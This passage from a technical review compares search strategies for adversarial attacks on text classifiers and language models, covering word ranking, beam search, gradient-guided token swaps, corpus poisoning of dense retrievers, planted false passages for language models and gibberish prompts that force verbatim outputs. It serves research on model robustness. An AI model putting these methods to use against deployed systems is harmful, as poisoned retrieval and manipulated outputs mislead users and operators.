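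| Beam, $b = 8$ | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

The genetic algorithm and particle swarm both keep 60 altered texts at a time. The genetic algorithm mixes pairs of them, favouring the more successful ones. Particle swarm changes words at random and mixes each text with the best versions found so far. The average query counts include only successful attacks, and the shares of words changed include only the reviews that every method attacked successfully.

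In this comparison, the deletion ranking was barely worth using. It took twice as many queries as random order and raised the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, or about four reviews in a thousand. Greedy search had a success rate almost nine points higher than the deletion ranking but took about six times as many queries.

The ranking did more to reduce the number of changes. On the same reviews with embedding substitutes, random order changed 8.18% of the words, masking order 6.48% and greedy search 3.41%. Compared with random order, masking order achieved a little over a third of the reduction that greedy search did.

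The ranking made a much larger difference to success with HowNet substitutes:

| Model and data | Random | Gradient | Deletion | PWWS | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 72.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| BERT, film reviews | 48.8% | 56.6% | 53.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
| BERT, SNLI | 82.6% | 68.4% | 84.8% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 88.3% | 90.0% | 95.2% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 68.0% | 76.6% | 80.2% | 86.2% | 87.6% |

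The top row is the best case for the deletion ranking. There, deletion beat random order by almost 20 points and came within 1.3 points of greedy search, using an average of 364 queries compared with 3,668 for greedy search. Averaged across the five pairings of model and dataset, deletion beat random order by 9.1 points with HowNet, 1.4 with embeddings and 0.5 with WordNet.

Yoo and colleagues do not explain why the source of substitutes matters so much. One likely reason is that some sources offer more substitutes that pass the constraints. With embeddings on SNLI, greedy search needed only seven queries on average for a successful attack, so most sentences must have had only a handful of permitted changes, too few for their order to matter much. HowNet seems to offer many more, and the search then has to choose which ones are worth the loss of similarity.

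### Wrong scores or interactions?

A fixed order can do worse than greedy search for two reasons. The scores may measure the wrong thing, since deleting a word can have a different effect from replacing it. Or the scores may be right for the original text but become wrong as changes accumulate, because the effect of changing one word can depend on which others have already changed.

PWWS helps to distinguish these because it includes the measured effect of each word's best substitute but computes the order only once. In the 15 comparisons, the deletion ranking trailed greedy search by an average of 5.3 points, and PWWS trailed it by 1.5. Better single-word scores therefore closed almost three-quarters of the gap without recomputing the order. The shares of words changed follow a similar pattern. For BERT on Yelp with embedding substitutes, PWWS changed 4.36% of the words, about 70% of the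 way from masking to greedy search.

This suggests that interactions cause the smaller part of the ranking's losses on these texts. The estimate is rough because PWWS multiplies the effect of each word's best substitute by the word's masking score, which may make its order worse. The benchmark didn't test a ranking based on the best substitute's effect alone. Greedy search is also an imperfect standard of comparison, since it can miss combinations.

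The largest gap between deletion and greedy search was 25 points, for BERT on film reviews with HowNet, and PWWS recovered 20 of those points. These reviews are short, so one or two wasted changes could use up most of the similarity allowance, and poor scores would hurt the search more than in a long review.

Gradient rankings gave uneven results. Masking matched or beat the gradient in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and deletion did so in nine. The worst case was BERT on SNLI with HowNet, where the gradient order's success rate was 14 points lower than random order's. As explained in the section on scoring, the length of a gradient vector doesn't show whether any particular replacement would help. Roth and colleagues add that gradient scores assume that the loss is nearly linear and that all other features stay fixed. They think neither assumption holds in most cases, but that attacks usually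 succeed anyway. In a fixed-order search, one reason may be that each actual replacement is tested on the model, so a bad gradient score affects the order of the search but doesn't determine which replacements are used.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. Their results partly support this, since greedy search trailed beam search with a width of eight by only 2.1 points on average. But both searches could be missing much better combinations. On Yelp with WordNet, particle swarm succeeded on 74.9% of reviews and greedy search on 63.2%, so greedy search failed on at least a tenth of the reviews for which some permitted combination would have worked.

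### When the ranking is worth its queries

The ranking saves so many queries on long texts that it is hard to do without, but on short texts it can use more queries than it saves. For BERT on SNLI with embedding substitutes, the deletion ranking averaged 22 queries, while greedy search averaged seven and succeeded slightly more often (19.8% against 18.5%). The ranking uses a query on every word, including those with no permitted substitute, whereas greedy search only tests changes it could make.

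PWWS has a similar problem, using more queries than greedy search in eight of the 15 comparisons, all eight on film reviews or SNLI. If replacing one word is enough to change the model's prediction, greedy search finds that replacement in its first round and stops. PWWS tests the same replacements, but also queries the model with each word masked in turn before it starts the attack.

Yoo and colleagues also capped the number of queries and recorded how many attacks had succeeded at each cap. At very low caps, random order and the gradient did better than deletion and masking, which were still using queries to build the ranking. Deletion and masking soon overtook random order as the cap rose. On Yelp and the film reviews, greedy and beam search overtook both at higher caps. They therefore recommend a ranking for long inputs or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.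 Particle swarm's success rate was only 1.2% higher on average than that of the widest beam, but it took 6.3 times as many queries, even after they left out one extreme case.

### Rank first, then test combinations

Lei and colleagues used single-word scores in a different way in 2019. Besides the theorems discussed earlier, they built an attack that ranks words by gradient but uses the ranking only to choose a shortlist. Each round has three steps:

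1. Compute the length of the gradient vector for every word and take the five largest.
2. Try every combination of permitted substitutes for those five words, including leaving some unchanged.
3. Keep the combination that raises the target class's probability most, then start again on the altered text.

With 15 substitutes for each word, step 2 could involve up to $16^5$ (about a million) combinations. Filters for meaning and grammar remove many substitutes and presumably left far fewer combinations, since the attack ran faster than greedy search.

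They compared it with two older methods on a convolutional text classifier, giving all three the same settings. One was a first-order attack, which uses the gradient to predict the effect of each substitute and then picks the substitutes with the best predictions. The other was greedy search. The success rates were:

| Data | Words allowed to change | First-order choice | Greedy, one word at a time | Joint search on five words |
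|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 5% | 9.9% | 26.2% | 39.7% |
| Fake news | 20% | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam emails | 5% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| Spam emails | 20% | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 5% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 20.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 20% | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The first-order attack and the joint search both use the gradient, but their results differ widely. The gradient was useful for deciding where to look for substitutes, but poor for making the final choice. At the 20% limit, the joint search took about a fifth to a quarter as long as greedy search because it skipped most of the text in each round.

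The gap between first-order choice and greedy search comes from two errors in first-order choice. The gradient can misjudge the effect of a single word, and adding up its predictions ignores interactions between words. Greedy search corrects the first error by running the model on each substitute, and the second by measuring later substitutes in the altered text. These figures don't show how much each correction contributed.

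The gap between greedy search and joint search seems to be better evidence of interactions, though noise may also contribute to it. Only joint search can find two words that work together when neither works alone. But the classifier used 5% dropout while making predictions, so the same text can get a different score each time. Lei and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one word may be too small to distinguish from this noise, whereas changing five words produces a larger difference.

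Noise from dropout could favour the joint search even if the replacements don't interact and their effects simply add up. Suppose five replacements each raise the target probability by 0.02, and dropout moves a typical reading by 0.05. When replacements are tested one at a time, a useful one often looks worse than a useless one with a lucky reading. Together, the five raise the probability by 0.10, which is easier to detect.

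Lei and colleagues say their method suited the convolutional classifier especially well partly because of dropout. In another experiment, they compared greedy word replacement with their full attack, which also paraphrases whole sentences. On the convolutional classifier, the full attack lowered accuracy by 15 to 35 points more than greedy search did. On an LSTM, the difference ranged from about six points in the full attack's favour to one point against it. This comparison isn't clean either, because the full attack could change 20% of words and greedy search 50%, but the results make it harder to credit the whole gain to interactions.

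The shortlist contains five words, a small part of a news article, and the joint search can find a useful pair only if both words have large gradients in the same round. Like CornerSearch on images, the search tests only combinations of features near the top of a single-feature ranking.

### Keeping several partial texts

Beam search is another way to correct early mistakes. Many beam attacks on text still rank the words once and visit them in that order, but they keep several versions of the altered text. In the example review, such a search could keep both "affecting" and "poignant" in place of "touching", then test which works better with the substitutes for "beautifully". This protects against a poor choice of substitute but doesn't correct the order in which the search visits the words.

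Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *BeamAttack*, measured the effect of the number of versions kept, attacking BERT on film reviews:

| Versions kept | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 101 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 150 | 15.3% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 313 | 15.1% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 516 | 15.1% |

Keeping ten versions instead of one raised the success rate by 3.6 points but took five times as many queries. The number of changed words stayed almost the same, which makes sense if that number depends mostly on the order in which the search visits words.

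The choice of substitutes mattered more than the width of the beam. Zhu and colleagues' basic search took its substitutes from word embeddings and succeeded on 89.0% of reviews. Substitutes proposed by BERT raised the success rate to 93.6% with the same number of queries. Using both sources raised it to 95.3%, with an average of 140 queries. That is a gain of 6.3 points for about 40 extra queries, while a wider beam gained 3.6 points for about 415. These results support Yoo and colleagues' complaint about comparisons that change the search and the substitutes together.

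The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2021) ranks words only when the text is short. It scores each word by multiplying the masking drop by a weight that favours words found in few training texts. On a long text, it skips the ranking and uses those queries to test substitutions. Each round tries one synonym of every content word, starting with the synonyms closest in meaning, and keeps the three best altered texts. If this fails, the attack switches to the short-text method.

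The same paper compares this attack with PWWS, using the same synonyms and counting an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words. For BERT, the results were:

| Data | PWWS success | PWWS queries | Beam success | Beam queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (long) | 94.7% | 3,009 | 100% | 1,313 |
| Yelp reviews (long) | 92.5% | 2,006 | 94.4% | 1,634 |
| SST-2 film reviews (short) | 79.9% | 307 | 91.6% | 403 |
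| SNLI (short) | 45.1% | 203 | 79.7% | 389 |

The query counts cover only texts that every attack in the comparison broke, so they leave out the hardest ones. On long texts, the attack that started without a ranking succeeded more often and used fewer queries than the one that used PWWS. But PWWS takes more queries than the other usual rankings, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the deletion order, which takes fewer. An attack using that order might have needed fewer queries than either.

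Much of the 35-point gap on SNLI may come from the experimental set-up. On the same dataset, Yoo and colleagues found a gap of at most 3.5 points between PWWS and beam search with a width of eight. They used different constraints and counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas Zhao and colleagues required a particular target class.

Zhao and colleagues also found that their improved beam search with a width of one beat an ordinary beam search with a width of six. The ordinary search has to replace the current word in every text it keeps, even if all the substitutes make the attack worse. The improved version also keeps the earlier texts, so it can skip a word. But these texts accumulate, and by the sixth word a search with a nominal width of one can hold seven texts. Part of its advantage may come from this extra width.

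### Beam search in 2025

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* extends Zhu and colleagues' attack by letting it delete words or leave them unchanged. The paper tests the extended attack on five kinds of misinformation, including propaganda, rumours and false claims about Covid-19. The targets are a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and a version of RoBERTa (a 2019 successor to BERT) trained on adversarial examples.

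The attack succeeded more often than BERT-ATTACK, a 2020 method that replaces words in order of importance, but it used many more queries. Against the hardened RoBERTa on propaganda, it succeeded on 97% of texts with an average of 10,287 queries, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 32% with an average of 118. Against BERT on Covid-19 posts, it succeeded on 98% with 2,629 queries, and BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 74% with 162.

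These gains don't show the effect of the beam alone, because the attack can also delete words and take substitutes from a language model that is given the surrounding text but not the word being replaced. A substitute can therefore fit the sentence but mean the opposite of the original word. In one example, the attack changed a statement that a band "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants".

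In a 2024 competition, human judges rated some of the altered texts and found that only 7% preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These figures may be worse than for the other tasks, because the judges saw only fact-checking texts, nearly all of them attacks on the hardened RoBERTa. But an adversarial example is usually required to keep the original meaning, so the success rates near 100% greatly overstate how often the search finds a valid one.

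Many of the successes also made little use of the beam because they changed only one word. This was the most common way to fool each classifier. The paper describes such cases as the majority, although its own counts of single-word substitutions suggest a little over a third of successful examples. The search still had to find the word, but it didn't have to account for the joint effect of several changes.

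The paper also tests a ranking that takes other words into account, using LIME, a 2016 method for explaining predictions. LIME makes many copies of a text, each missing a different set of words, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on those copies. A word's weight in the linear model reflects its average effect across many contexts. This should help with redundant words, since some copies will lack one of them and show how much the other matters.

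The results were mixed. LIME got a better overall score than one-word masking in three of seven small comparisons, and one of those three differences was negligible. The score combines success with similarity to the original text. For BERT on rumours, LIME lowered the success rate from 90% to 70%. LIME also used 1.7 to 7.5 times as many queries as masking. To save time, the experimenters had cut the number of altered copies from the usual 5,000 to 500, which may have made LIME's weights unreliable for longer texts such as the rumour threads.

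All the classifiers in these tests are small by current standards. The 2025 comparison by Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, described earlier, shows that the ranking is still practical to run against a larger model, Llama 3. It doesn't measure how much better the ranking is than random order, the result that varied most between datasets and substitutes on BERT.

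## Does it carry over to large language models?

The attacks on reviews gave each word at most about 50 substitutes. If any token can go in any position, a passage of 30 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,500 has about 975,000 single swaps, too many to test with one query each before making the first change. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, put the number of possible passages of this size at about $10^{135}$. Searches over tokens therefore use the gradient to estimate the effect of every swap at once, and query the model only for the most promising ones.

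### Gradient-guided token search

This is a form of discrete optimisation, which looks for the best choice among separate options with nothing in between. Each round has four steps:

1. One backward pass estimates the effect of every swap at every position.
2. The swaps with the best estimates form a shortlist.
3. The searcher runs the model on the shortlisted swaps, or on a sample of them, to measure their true effects.
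4. The searcher keeps the best swap if it improves the text, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

The estimate works like HotFlip's, but with tokens in place of characters. Let $\ell$ be the loss that the searcher wants to lower, $e_t$ the embedding (list of numbers) of the token now at position $i$, and $e_v$ the embedding of its replacement. Then

$$\ell(a_{i \to v}) - \ell(a) \;\approx\; (e_v - e_t)^\top \nabla_i\, \ell(a)$$

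where $a$ is the current text and $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. All 975,000 estimates come from the same 30 gradient vectors.

The first step estimates the effect of each swap as if the rest of the text stayed the same. That is true when each round makes only one swap, so the estimate needs no assumption about how swaps combine. It does assume that the loss is nearly linear between the two tokens, and the third step corrects for that by running the model. The fourth step accounts for interactions with earlier swaps by computing the new gradient and running the new tests starting from the altered text.

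This is greedy search with a shortlist, so it can miss two swaps that help only when made together. The searcher relies on the full independence assumption only when applying several swaps from the same round.

### Does the gradient pick the right swap?

It usually does not carry over, according to measurements by Su and colleagues. They attacked dense retrievers, networks of about BERT's size that turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match the query's. The attacker adds one 30-token passage to the collection, aiming to have it come up for as many queries as possible. In one test, the gradient identified the best swap only 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time.

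The shortlist therefore has to be long enough and cover the right positions. In the version of HotFlip that Su and colleagues tested, each round picks one position at random and tests the 150 tokens with the best estimates there. If none of them helps, a later round can pick the same position and repeat the same tests. Their own method, approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD), also runs 150 tests per round, but on the five tokens with the best estimates at each of the 30 positions. If none of those helps, it moves on to the next five at each position.

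Su and colleagues compared the shortlists on 400 random samples, pooling the candidates from HotFlip, AGGD and a method that draws candidates at random. AGGD's shortlist contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, and HotFlip's less than 13%. They then ran each search for 2,000 rounds and counted how often the passage appeared among the top 20 results from 10,000 passages:

| Retriever and test queries | Random candidates | HotFlip | AGGD |
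|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 66.9% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| ANCE, Natural Questions | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% |
| ANCE, MS MARCO | 49.4% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| DPR, Natural Questions | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The column for random candidates is a baseline, like random word order in the tests on reviews. That search tests as many candidates per round as the gradient search but doesn't rank them. On Natural Questions, the gradient more than doubled the success rate against ANCE but added only 11 or 12 points against Contriever, which was easy to fool even without it. Nothing worked against this version of DPR. As with word importance ranking, how much the ranking helps depends heavily on the target.

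A ranking that is right 9% of the time can still be this useful because the searcher tests the ranking's suggestions before accepting any. But a better shortlist doesn't always improve the final result. Su and colleagues also used both methods in an attack that plants false passages for a language model to read. Across seven models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, and two datasets, the success rates of the two methods never differed by more than five points, and HotFlip was ahead in three of the 14 comparisons.

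### Merging several swaps

Keeping only one swap per round is slow. With 2,000 rounds of 150 tests, Su and colleagues ran the model 300,000 times to write 30 tokens, though one exact round of greedy search would take more than three times as many runs. If the five best swaps in a round are at five different positions, a searcher could use one-shot combination within the larger search, applying all five at once in the hope of saving four rounds.

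Testing each swap alone misses interactions between pairs of swaps. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with 5 swaps to 190 with 20.

Even mild interference between swaps limits how many are worth merging. Suppose that each swap lowers the loss by 0.1 on its own, and that each pair of merged swaps reduces the total gain by 0.02. Five swaps form ten pairs, so together they lower the loss by $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. A sixth swap adds nothing, and merging 11 doesn't lower the loss at all. The searcher can detect a bad merge by running the model once on the merged text and comparing the result with the best single swap, but this doesn't show which swaps to leave out.

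HotFlip's bulk version and the first-order attack that Lei and colleagues tested both combined changes, and did worse than step-by-step searches. But nobody had tested those changes individually, so poor estimates of each one's effect could explain much of the difference. Combining changes that have each passed a test should work better, though these two results don't show by how much.

### Prompts whose tokens depend on each other

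Another way to study joint effects is to take a finished combination apart. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) used gradient-guided search to find 20-token prompts that look like gibberish but make a language model output a given sentence word for word. The sentences included openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines and first lines of business emails. The search succeeded on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, 29% of the headlines and 20% of the email lines. It succeeded on Vicuna, another chatbot of the same size, for 66%, 40% and 35% respectively.

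A search that changes one token at a time can thus build combinations that work very well. For the Wikipedia sentences, the prompts gave the smaller Llama 2 model an average loss of 0.60 per target token, compared with 1.9 when the prompt was simply a request to repeat the sentence. (Vicuna was the other way round, with 0.26 for the gibberish and 0.09 for the request.)

Cherepanova and Zou then removed or replaced tokens in the successful prompts. Changing a single token made over 70% of them fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. If success were a sum of contributions from the 20 tokens, removing one at random would reduce it by a twentieth on average, and about 95% of the prompts would still work, but fewer than 30% did. Measured by success, this is close to an AND pattern across most of the prompt.

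Success is a strict measure, though, because one wrong word in the output counts as a failure. A prompt that barely works can therefore fail after a small loss of probability, even if the tokens' effects on the log-probability add up exactly. The test shows that most of the tokens must be present together, but not how strongly they interact in the loss the search was lowering.

It does show that single tokens are a poor guide to how such a prompt works. On average, about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence, but the number of shared tokens had almost no correlation with success (0.06), so the prompts probably don't work simply by supplying part of the answer. Deletion scores wouldn't help much either, because when removing almost any token breaks the prompt, nearly all the tokens tie for first.

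### A beam search for hard translations

A searcher can use beam search instead of merging swaps. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) does this to make harder tests for machine translation. The search lowers the score from a network that takes an English sentence and predicts how well systems will translate it. A second network penalises ungrammatical sentences.

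The search keeps a beam of 50 texts. In each round, it computes gradients for all of them, shortlists 200 swaps, and samples 64 altered versions of each text. It runs the networks on all of the roughly 3,200 altered texts and keeps the best, plus 15 chosen at random so that the beam doesn't fill up with near-copies. The shortlist compares swaps at different positions using only the gradient entry for the new token. A proper first-order estimate also subtracts the entry for the old token, as in the formula above, so the shortlist can favour the wrong positions. Scoring the altered texts corrects this error only for the shortlisted swaps.

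This search can change the same word more than once, unlike fixed-order search. After a change, a position is frozen for two rounds and then becomes available again. In one example, the seed was "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today", and the search changed "report" to "duo", then "plate", then "maya". By then the text was nonsense, and a second search, which looked only for fluency, turned it into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The meaning changed completely, which is acceptable here because the new sentence only has to be hard to translate.

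Kalikman and colleagues tested 200 sentences in five languages with three translation systems, including Gemini 3 Flash:

| Source text | Predicted quality (the score being lowered) | Translation quality (xCOMET) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrased by a model | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Two words replaced by a prompted language model | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Search, whole words only | 0.02 | 0.86 |
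| Search in two phases | 0.00 | 0.82 |

xCOMET is a separate automatic measure on which 1 is a perfect translation. The whole-word search changed one to three words and lowered the predicted quality far more than a language model did when asked to replace two. On xCOMET the two tied. The search had found combinations that worked on the network it was attacking, and much of the advantage did not carry over to real translations. The two-phase search did lower xCOMET further than anything else in the table.

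Part of that difficulty came from odd English. Human raters scored the originals 4.0 for grammar on a five-point scale and the two-phase texts 2.4. Their ratings of translation quality fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error. The comparisons are with other rewriting methods, so they show that the whole method works to some extent, but not how much the beam contributes.

### Prompt formats

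Larger parts of a prompt can also be features. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied the layout of prompts without changing their content. Its features include the punctuation after a label such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, capitalization, and the numbering style for answer options. The paper tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

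A single format change can have a very large effect. In one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when the model's answer was taken to be the option it gave the highest probability. In another table, which counts the model as correct only if its output begins with the right answer, what appears to be the same pair of formats scored 61% with the colons and 33% without. A ranking of format changes can therefore reverse when the searcher scores the answers differently.

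Sclar and colleagues tried 500 random prompt formats on 31 tasks and checked whether a single feature of the format could predict accuracy. For each feature, they compared the accuracies of formats with one setting against those with another. Grouping formats by the punctuation after labels separated the middle halves of the two groups' accuracies in 43% of tasks, and nearly their whole ranges in 22%. For capitalisation, the figures were 3% and 0%. The researchers conclude that few format features predict performance on their own.

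This is consistent with additive effects. Suppose capital letters always add one point of accuracy and the punctuation adds anywhere from zero to 20. The ranges of accuracy with and without capitals would then overlap almost entirely, but a one-at-a-time test would still measure both features' effects correctly.

Another experiment by Sclar and colleagues comes closer to testing additivity. They made one small change to a format, then another to the result, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. Across 24 tasks with 300 such triples of formats each, this happened in 32.4% of triples for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. If the three accuracies came in random order, the figure would be 33.3%. They conclude that searches that move from format to format in small steps may not work well.

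If effects were additive and the two changes involved different features, accuracy would move in the same direction twice in half the triples, because each change would be equally likely to help or hurt whatever the other did. Two successive changes to the same feature, such as from a colon to a dash to a line break, would give a third even with perfect additivity. A mixture of the two cases should give a figure between a third and a half. The observed third therefore suggests that format features interact, but noise would also produce it, and many of the differences were small. Only 24% of single changes moved accuracy by five points or more under this way of scoring, and each accuracy was measured on 250 questions. The experiment tests smoothness, and it is weaker evidence about additivity than the match with chance suggests.

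Single effects also transferred badly between models. When one of two formats did better on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it also did better on the 13-billion version only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A searcher would have to rank the changes again for each model.

Sclar and colleagues' own search tests complete formats instead of ranking features, and gives more test questions to the formats that look best or worst so far. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, it estimated the gap between the best and worst formats to within one point, compared with four points when every format got an equal share. Testing complete formats measures joint effects directly, but it is impractical with $10^{135}$ combinations.

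### Which passages does an answer depend on?

The best evidence that effects nearly add up comes from work on how language models use documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to find which sentences in a supplied text led a model to give a particular response. Like LIME, their method removes random sets of sentences, each sentence having an even chance of staying, and records the probability $p$ of the original response each time. It then fits

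$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \;\approx\; b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. This is the independence assumption on the log-odds scale, with $w_i$ as the effect of sentence $i$.

In one example, Llama 3 answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, two of which mattered. The log-odds of the answer fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Estimating the sentences' weights took only 32 random removals, whereas testing each sentence alone would take 98 queries. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. Lasso suits this problem because a response usually depends on only a few sentences.

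Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the smaller Phi-3-mini. One test removed the one, three or five top-ranked sentences together and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. With 32 random removals, the linear model matched or beat leaving out one sentence at a time, which takes one removal per sentence, even though the texts in one dataset averaged 166 sentences. Its weights also predicted well how different random removals would rank by effect. They describe linear models as "often quite faithful", which allows for exceptions.

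But success at this task doesn't require the effects to be additive. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the response counts as 1 when either is present and 0 when both are missing. As with redundant words, removing only one has no effect. In the random removals, though, the other copy is missing half the time, so the linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 1, which is exactly the effect of removing both. The linear model predicts the joint effect correctly despite the strong interaction because its weights average over many contexts.

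For the same reason, these weights differ from the single effects in the earlier sections. *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on computing leave-one-out scores more efficiently, describes the linear model in ContextCite as an approximation to those scores. The weights and scores agree when the effects of sentences are additive, but can differ widely when sentences repeat each other.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the weights in a way much like one-shot combination. They kept only the top-ranked sentences and asked the model to answer again. Answers improved on both datasets they tried, so the ranking picked useful sets of sentences. It had some help on the dataset whose questions need facts from several documents. There they kept every document that contained a top-ranked sentence, so a related sentence with a low score could still be included.

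*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same sparse linear fit to individual tokens, again on the grounds that a response often depends on only a few sources. Additivity is more likely when few sources matter, since two important sentences form only one pair that could interact. In a prompt where nearly all of 20 tokens matter, like those of Cherepanova and Zou, up to 190 pairs could interact.

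## Where do feature interactions break the ranking?

Two changes can interact differently depending on which other changes the attacker has already made. In the earlier example of three changes that work only together, the first two have an interaction of 0 on the original input and 1 once the third has been made. Researchers have to average over these contexts to give each pair a single number.

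### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in game theory in 1999, is one such average. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, applied it to adversarial perturbations, the changes that an attack makes to an image. For a set $\Omega$ of $n$ changes, the index for changes $i$ and $j$ is

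$$\bar I(i,j) = \sum_{S \subseteq \Omega \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the interaction between $i$ and $j$ when the changes in $S$ are already in place. The weights add up to 1 and give each size of $S$ the same total weight.

With three changes there are only two contexts for each pair, the third change being absent or present, and each has a weight of ½. Suppose the single effects are 3, 2 and 1. Changes 1 and 2 together gain 4, changes 1 and 3 gain 4, changes 2 and 3 gain 3, and all three gain 8. Then:

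| Pair | Interaction, third change absent | Interaction, third change present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 | 8 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 | 8 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 | 8 − 4 − 4 + 3 = 3 | 1.5 |

Changes 1 and 2 are partly redundant without change 3 but reinforce each other with it.

The single effects sum to 6, which is 2 less than the joint effect. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a general formula for this gap. It equals a weighted sum of the interactions between pairs of changes, with more weight on interactions measured when few other changes are present. In the example, each pair's interaction has a weight of ⅔ when the third change is absent and ⅓ when it is present, so the three pairs contribute 0, 1 and 1.

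Computing the index exactly for one pair takes $2^n$ queries. The average over all pairs is far cheaper, because most terms cancel:

$$\text{average of } \bar I(i,j) = \frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \Big( \big[f(\Omega) - f(\Omega \setminus \{i\})\big] - f(i) \Big)$$

The term in square brackets is the amount change $i$ adds when the attacker makes it last, and $f(i)$ is the amount it adds when made first. A ranking uses only $f(i)$. In the example, the changes add 3, 2 and 1 when made first, but 5, 4 and 4 when made last. Computing the average takes $2n + 2$ queries, or 514 for 256 changes. The average can be near zero even when interactions are strong, because positive and negative interactions cancel.

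### Interactions inside image perturbations

Wang, Ren and colleagues divided each perturbation into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and measured how the patches interacted in attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Their score was the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit.

A single-step gradient attack computes the gradient once, on the original image, and moves the whole distance in one step. A multi-step attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The single-step attack resembles one-shot combination because neither accounts for how one change alters the effect of another.

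The proof that the multi-step attack produces larger average interactions relies on approximations, including small second derivatives. In tests with perturbations of equal size on a ResNet and a DenseNet, two types of convolutional image classifier, the multi-step perturbations also had larger interactions than both the single-step ones and random noise. An attack that recomputes its scores therefore tends to find changes that reinforce each other, which a single round of scoring would miss.

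Wang and colleagues also measured two attacks designed to work on networks other than the one they were made for. One averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and the other relies more on the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections.

| Attack | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-step | 0.422 | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.784 |
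| Averaged over noise | 0.097 | 0.270 | 0.242 | 0.137 |
| Shortcut gradients | −0.012 | 0.037 | 0.395 | 0.308 |

These averages seem to leave out the division by $n-1$, since the joint effects would otherwise be implausibly large. If so, a typical patch on ResNet-152 raised the wrong class's lead by about 0.9 more when it came last than first. The other two attacks had much smaller average interactions on the same networks, so the strength of interactions depends on the attack as well as the model.

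Perturbations with larger interactions were also less likely to fool a different network. Wang and colleagues found this correlation by varying the attack's settings while holding the size of the perturbation fixed. They then added a penalty on interactions to the attack. With the penalty, the success rate of perturbations made on DenseNet-201 and tested on Inception-v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%.

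For perturbations made on three networks at once, the penalty raised the attack's success rate on five of six other networks but lowered it from 99.9% to 94.1% on ResNet-152, one of the three. Some interactions therefore seem to help mainly against the network on which the attack found them. If an attacker ranks changes on a substitute model, ignoring interactions might reduce success on the real target less than it does on the substitute. But these perturbations change the whole image slightly, and the experiments did not test rankings of a few pixels.

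### Why larger changes weaken the ranking

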